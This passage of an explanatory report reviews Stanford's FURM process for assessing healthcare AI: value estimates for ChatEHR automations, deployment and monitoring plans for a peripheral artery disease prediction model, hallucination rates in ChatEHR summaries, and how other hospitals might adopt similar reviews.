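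*Effects of Real-Time Notification of AI-Detected Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium* (Dudum, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial in the journal Circulation. Like the earlier study, the trial measured statin prescriptions, and a prescription helps only if the patient takes the drug and would otherwise have had a heart attack or stroke. A much larger Stanford trial, *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), is designed to enroll 40,000 people who have had a CT scan for lung cancer screening, and to compare deaths, heart attacks and strokes after calcium notifications with those after reminders about treatment guidelines.

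Another trial, CorCal, gives some reason for caution about what this one will find. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported that basing statin decisions on coronary calcium led to no fewer cardiovascular events than basing them on traditional risk factors. There were fewer events than the researchers expected, so CorCal could have missed a real difference. Its result also may not apply to Stanford's notifications, because CorCal compared two ways of deciding who needs a statin, while the notifications prompt a decision that might not otherwise happen.

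Of the other four models, the documentation tool was being implemented and the oncology, heart-attack and sepsis models were on hold, according to the 2024 paper. In December 2024, Stanford HAI still cited a risk model for cancer patients as an example of FURM's work, but didn't say whether the project had expanded to more types of cancer.

### The 2026 value-assessment tool

Stanford has since standardized how it estimates the value of some AI projects. Shah and colleagues describe a tool that the finance team built for "automations", in which a language model carries out a fixed task on many patient records. The tool sorts benefits into cost savings, time savings and revenue growth. It makes a cautious projection for the first year and another for about the third year, when staff should be used to the workflow. The team can estimate an automation's value at the proposal stage, during implementation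 and once it is in use.

Most of the money from an automation that helps move patients to a lower-acuity unit (one for patients who need less intensive care) comes from freeing beds for sicker patients. Its 1,700 transfers a year bring in an estimated $2.4 million to $3.3 million in additional revenue. It also saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day, labor worth about $100,000 a year. Another automation, which looks for patients eligible for hospice care, saves about 6,570 hours a year. The team found its financial impact hard to estimate, partly because the hospital has no dedicated hospice unit.

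For ChatEHR's chat interface, which people use for many different tasks, the team estimated only the time saved. About 100 people use it each day and ask about three questions each. The team assumed that each question saves 10 minutes of searching through a chart:

100 users × 3 questions × 10 minutes = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours a day

At $120 an hour, the time saved is worth $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million a year. The language models cost about $20,000 a year to run, excluding the staff time spent developing the interface. The estimate assumes that each use saves 10 minutes and that use is the same every day of the year. If the real saving were five minutes, the estimate would fall to $1.1 million.

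Shah and colleagues put the total savings at $6 million in the first year but don't show how they added it up. The chat interface and the transfer automation account for $4.7 million to $5.6 million. Also valuing the hospice automation's hours at $120 each would bring the total to between $5.5 million and $6.4 million, which may be roughly how they reached the figure. A proposed automation for transfers to Stanford's community hospital could save another $2.3 million to $3.2 million a year, but it was still under consideration.

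Calling this total "savings" is generous, because around half of it is extra revenue and much of the rest is time that the hospital still pays for. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that saved minutes often come in fragments too short for other work. The estimate is useful for comparing projects, but it doesn't mean that the hospital's budget fell by $6 million.

The total also leaves out the benefit to patients. Shah and colleagues describe a case in which a pathologist could not identify a cancer after almost 70 stains. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital, which led to a definite answer. They couldn't put a price on that benefit. They suggest judging AI projects as a portfolio, just as hospitals use income from specialty care to support primary care.

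Sharp described a similar approach in the webinar that Healthcare Innovation covered. In its FURM assessments, Stanford separates "hard" value from "soft" value. Hard value includes revenue and savings, as well as shorter stays, fewer readmissions and relief for services where demand far exceeds capacity. Soft value includes the benefits of tools like AI scribes, which Stanford uses because they improve visits for doctors and patients, even though doctors don't see more patients. Under this approach, a project like the heart-attack model could justify funding without paying for itself if the committee gives enough weight to benefits that don't appear in the budget.

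## Deployment, monitoring and use by other health systems

If the committee advances a project, the team plans in Stage 2 how to turn the proposal into a working system. When no model exists yet, the team recommends what the model should predict and how to train it. It also writes an evaluation protocol, which lists measures to calculate on past patients' records and again in live use, so that it can compare the results. The rest of the plan covers the data sources, the computers that will run the model, staff training and the named owners.

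### The Stage 2 plan for PAD

In the sample report in *Standing on FURM ground*, a patient counts as having PAD only if the record contains at least two separate codes for it. The team excluded data from the 60 days before the diagnosis so the model couldn't learn from codes connected with the diagnosis. The team also planned to use nine patients without PAD for every patient with it, to match how common the disease is.

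Cloud software fetches patient records in batches, runs the model, sends the predictions back to the electronic health record, and saves the data and predictions for monitoring. The budget owner comes from cardiovascular health, the clinical champion is a vascular medicine specialist, and the application owner is a director of digital health technology. None of them works in primary care, where the alerts would appear. By the 2025 launch, the project had collaborators in primary care, including a family doctor whom Tsering quotes.

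The team did not explain why it chose a random forest over the deep learning model. The reason may have been practical, since a random forest is usually simpler to run and retrain. The Stage 2 report lists only one performance measure, the AUC, and gives no minimum for it, so readers can't tell how low the AUC would have had to be for the team to reject the model.

King, Banks and colleagues (2026), in *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, criticize FURM because its Stage 2 has no standard criteria for deciding whether a model performs well enough, though they accept that the decision to go ahead follows a well-informed process. They ran into this problem while building a chatbot to help people quit smoking. Early tests went well, but the project's leaders wanted a concrete benchmark before releasing it.

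Their proposed test is for chatbots and other tools built on large language models. The developers ask a different language model to suggest 25 relevant topics and write 100 questions about them. Experts replace any unrealistic questions, and the developers then put the questions to the chatbot in random order, no more than ten at a time. At least three experts independently mark problematic responses, such as those containing harmful fabrications or biased language. To pass, the chatbot must meet a threshold that the developers set in advance and handle off-topic questions acceptably.

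King and colleagues describe 100 questions as a pragmatic choice, but the sample is fairly small. Even if the experts found no problems in 100 responses, the true rate of problems could plausibly be as high as 3%. The test also wouldn't work for the PAD model, which produces a probability instead of text. For such a model, the team could use APLUS to find the lowest accuracy at which the workflow still does better than flagging everyone, and make that the minimum in Stage 2. This would answer the criticism without setting the same standard for workflows with very different staffing.

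### Silent and loud deployment

Stage 3 begins with a plan for silent deployment, in which the model runs on live data but staff don't see its output. A sepsis model, for example, would score every patient in intensive care without sending alerts. The team checks that the model runs properly, that the data and predictions resemble those from past records, and that neither changes much during the test.

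For PAD, the team planned to train the model on Stanford's research database but run it on another that draws on the hospital's live record system. A diagnosis or lab test might appear differently in the two databases, and silent deployment can reveal such differences before they affect patients. The stages seem to have overlapped. The Stage 2 report recommends silent deployment as the next step, but the Stage 1 report already includes results from a month of it.

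In a loud deployment, staff act on the output, and the team measures the effects on patients and on how staff behave. The PAD plan is a randomized trial:

1. The model scores all eligible patients, and the team sorts them from highest to lowest risk.
2. A medical assistant reviews the patients on the list, who then go into either an outreach group or a control group.
3. Nurses contact the outreach group, if the patient's primary care doctor agrees, and offer an ABI test and a visit to a vascular specialist.
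4. Control patients get no outreach and can't enter the screening again for a period provisionally set at 18 months.

The team would repeat the process monthly, or as often as needed to keep the nurses' queue full. The primary endpoint is a PAD diagnosis. Other outcomes include new statin prescriptions, surgery, emergency visits, quality of life and deaths. Heart attacks, strokes and amputations would be left for longer follow-up. The plan sets the trial's length at 12 months but leaves the number of patients and the statistical power undecided.

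A randomized trial is a good choice because patients with high scores differ from other patients in many ways. But the plan calls for randomizing "every other patient", which could mean alternating between groups. If so, the medical assistant would know which group the next patient would join, and this could influence who passes the review. Using a random number to assign each patient would avoid the problem.

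The primary endpoint is also easy to meet. If nurses offer a test for an underdiagnosed disease to only one group, that group will almost certainly have more diagnoses. That would show that the workflow finds patients, but not that finding them early prevents amputations or heart attacks.

The plan makes this harder to learn because it allows the design to change after three months if any measure shows early signs of benefit. The trial would then become a stepped-wedge trial, in which everyone eventually gets the intervention, starting at randomly assigned times. An increase in diagnoses could trigger the change long before the team knew anything about amputations, and the change would shrink the group that never received outreach.

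Tsering's article on the launch doesn't mention randomization, so it is unclear whether the hospital carried out this plan. The UC San Diego trial of PAD screening uses a stepped-wedge design from the start, but it randomizes whole sites, which begin screening at 13-week intervals. It therefore appears to be a separate project.

### Monitoring a prediction that takes a year to check

The PAD model predicts whether a patient will be diagnosed with the disease within a year. The team can record a diagnosis as soon as it happens, but has to wait the full year to confirm that a patient wasn't diagnosed. The AUC and the share of flagged patients who have the disease both depend on these negative outcomes, so the team can't calculate them until a year after the predictions. By then, the model could have been giving poor predictions for months.

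The team measures the model's sensitivity, the share of patients with PAD whom it flagged, because this requires only confirmed diagnoses. If 20 patients are diagnosed within three months of their prediction and the model had flagged 16 of them, its sensitivity at three months is 80%. The team tracks early and late diagnoses separately because a disease that doctors are about to find anyway may be easier to predict.

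This measure can overstate the model's performance once staff start acting on its predictions. Suppose 40 patients have undiagnosed PAD, the model flags 30 of them, and all 30 test positive. If doctors don't test the other ten, those patients stay undiagnosed, and the sensitivity calculated from the records is 100% instead of 75%. The control group could help correct for this, because a flag doesn't lead to a test in that group. The plan mentions untested patients only in connection with retraining.

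The plan also includes measures that don't depend on a diagnosis. Each month, the team compares the patients' data and the model's predictions with those from the original test data, and breaks the predictions down by age, race, sex and ethnicity. It also measures uptake, the share of the outreach group that staff contact and order an ABI test for, and adoption, the share of contacted patients who complete the test.

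A change of more than one standard deviation in any of these measures, or in early sensitivity, triggers a review. The plan doesn't make clear which standard deviation this is. If it is the standard deviation between patients, only a very large change would trigger a review. For example, with an average risk of 10% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average would have to rise above 25%. If it is the normal variation from month to month, each measure would set off a false alarm in about a third of months, assuming a normal distribution. With many measures, the team would probably have something to investigate every month.

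When a trigger occurs, engineers first look for changes in the data feeding the model. If they find none, data scientists ask the clinicians who use the model what has changed. The team may leave the model unchanged if patients have become sicker but the model still finds those with PAD. Retraining is difficult because new data also take a year to become complete, so the team suggests that future versions could learn from ABI results instead.

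The team reviews the need for updates every three months in the first year, and then annually if the process is stable. Once a year, the data scientists, clinical champions and budget owner can retire the model if it performs too poorly to keep and they can't retrain it. The nurses then stop receiving lists of patients. The plan has no equivalent rule for a model that predicts well but doesn't improve patients' health, even though FURM exists largely because this can happen.

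### The 2025 monitoring framework

The framework that Keyes and colleagues published in December 2025 applies to all of Stanford's deployed AI. Each monitoring plan must specify what to measure, when to review it, who is responsible and what they should do if something goes wrong. The measures fall under three principles. The PAD plan predates the framework but included measures under all three.

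| Principle | What staff check | Example from the PAD plan | Example from ChatEHR's chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Whether the system runs properly | Changes in the data pipeline | Response times and errors |
| Performance | Whether the output is accurate | Sensitivity at three months | False statements in summaries |
| Impact | Whether the system is worth using | Completed ABI tests and treatment | Clinical or operational benefit |

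OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, an AI consultancy's summary of the framework, states that Stanford has written monitoring plans for 12 deployments. The hospital expanded one of these, the automation that looks for patients eligible for hospice care, after reviewing all three kinds of measures. For another, the PAD model, a review found that some workflow steps fell short of the required thresholds, and changes to the workflow then increased the rate at which patients were examined for PAD.

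If this account is accurate, monitoring has already led Stanford to change how it uses the PAD model. But OwnYourAI gives no figures for the improvement, and more examinations don't necessarily mean better health. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, describes how Stanford monitors another model, which predicts low-value lab tests. Stanford tracks how often clinicians accept or override the model's alerts and collects their comments.

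Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring may be hard for health systems with limited resources, and that departments in a large organization may disagree about what counts as success.

### Monitoring ChatEHR

In *Trust but verify* (2025), a talk about deploying language models at Stanford, Keyes said that the three principles work for any model but that accuracy was the hardest to monitor for language models because they can do so many things. One example is ChatEHR, which loads a patient's chart directly into the language model. Its predecessor, SecureGPT, was a secure web application that required staff to copy and paste from charts. ChatEHR users choose which types of data and what period to include, and the software splits up records that are too long for the model to process at once.

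Shah and colleagues tested the chat interface with 15 people in January 2025 and with more than 150 by June. On September 9, they made it available to about 7,000 doctors and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. They asked users to watch a training video that stressed checking the answers before making decisions. In the first three months, the interface had 23,000 sessions.

ChatEHR's automations are easier to monitor than the chat interface because each has a fixed task. Clinicians prepare a set of patient records with the correct answers, and the team tests the automation on these records again whenever it changes the language model. The team also periodically retrieves some of the records again to check that ChatEHR still receives the right data. When clinicians agree or disagree with an output in their daily work, the team adds their judgments to the test set.

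Shah and colleagues used MedHELM, Stanford's collection of 37 benchmarks based on a list of 121 medical tasks, to help choose language models for ChatEHR. But they found benchmarks insufficient for monitoring the chat interface, because no test set can cover everything people might ask. Instead, they sort users' questions by type of task, collect user ratings and look for errors in summaries, the most common task.

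To find errors, Shah and colleagues break each summary into individual claims and check them against the patient's record. A claim is a hallucination if nothing in the record supports it, such as a procedure that was never recorded. It is an inaccuracy if it contradicts the record, such as a lab value of 5.0 when the record has 3.5. They estimate that the average summary contains 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, or about 2.3 errors in total.

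If errors occurred independently and at the same rate in every summary, only about 10% of summaries would have no errors. The real share is probably higher, because long or complicated records are likely to produce several errors each. The average also counts a slightly wrong date the same as an invented diagnosis, and it doesn't include omissions, such as a missing allergy. Still, with an error rate this high, users have good reason to check the summaries, as the training video advises, although checking takes up some of the time saved.

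### What other hospitals can use

Callahan and colleagues published FURM so that other health systems could do similar assessments. The paper includes blank templates for all three stages, the sample PAD reports and example questions for the ethics interviews. APLUS is free to use, but it is the only part of Stage 1 that exists as software. A hospital still needs patient data, staffing figures, estimates of how much each outcome matters to patients, and someone who can program the workflow in Python.

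The other parts depend on people. The financial projections require confidential data and help from the finance department, which Callahan and colleagues say may be harder to arrange elsewhere. They can share their methods for these projections and for the ethical review only as playbooks and interview guides. Stanford's IT department also has software engineers, product managers and data scientists who work directly with university researchers, while a small hospital that buys its AI from vendors may have no such staff.

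Monitoring may be the hardest part to copy. Most institutions or research groups in the interviews reported in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* used ad hoc methods to monitor AI. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic medical center recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the center started with yearly checks. The researcher Ravi Parikh told Scientific American that many institutions don't routinely monitor how their algorithms perform. The PAD plan's monthly measurements would be a big increase in monitoring for hospitals like these.

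Sharing the work could help smaller hospitals. Callahan and colleagues belong to the Coalition for Health AI, a group that develops guidance on medical AI, and planned to distribute their playbooks through it. They also offered their services to a proposed national network of "assurance laboratories" that would test AI for health systems. An outside laboratory could check a model's accuracy or interview patients, but the hospital would have to tell it how many appointments a local specialist has free. The PAD simulation suggests that this number can matter more than the choice of model.

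Hospitals can also choose a different framework. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* describes the staff, committees, criteria and documents a health system needs to review AI before deployment and monitor it afterward. It draws on a literature review, interviews that included patients, and a design workshop. Reviewers use a screening checklist to decide which tools need an in-depth review. A hospital with many vendor products and few data scientists would probably find FAIR-AI easier to start with. It could reserve FURM's simulation and financial projections for expensive projects whose benefit depends on staff capacity, where they are more useful.

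### Use outside Stanford

Published examples of FURM's influence elsewhere are mostly adaptations and proposals. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, an expert consensus paper, uses FURM's account of how predictions, clinical protocols and staff capacity interact. It advises emergency physicians to find the exact point in the workflow where a tool's recommendation would appear, then judge whether staff could act on it despite long waits, queues for CT scans and alert fatigue. It also recommends simulations, so departments can drop an unpromising tool early. This advice doesn't show that any emergency department has completed an assessment.

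King and colleagues at the University of Utah used FURM as a point of comparison and proposed their own test to complement it. The UC San Diego trial brings a related PAD screening tool to other hospitals, but a hospital can adopt such a tool without adopting Stanford's review method.

A report from another health system would be better evidence if it described the proposal assessed, the staff time needed and the decision made. Hospitals often keep such reviews confidential, as Stanford did with its financial figures, so FURM may have more users than the published literature suggests.
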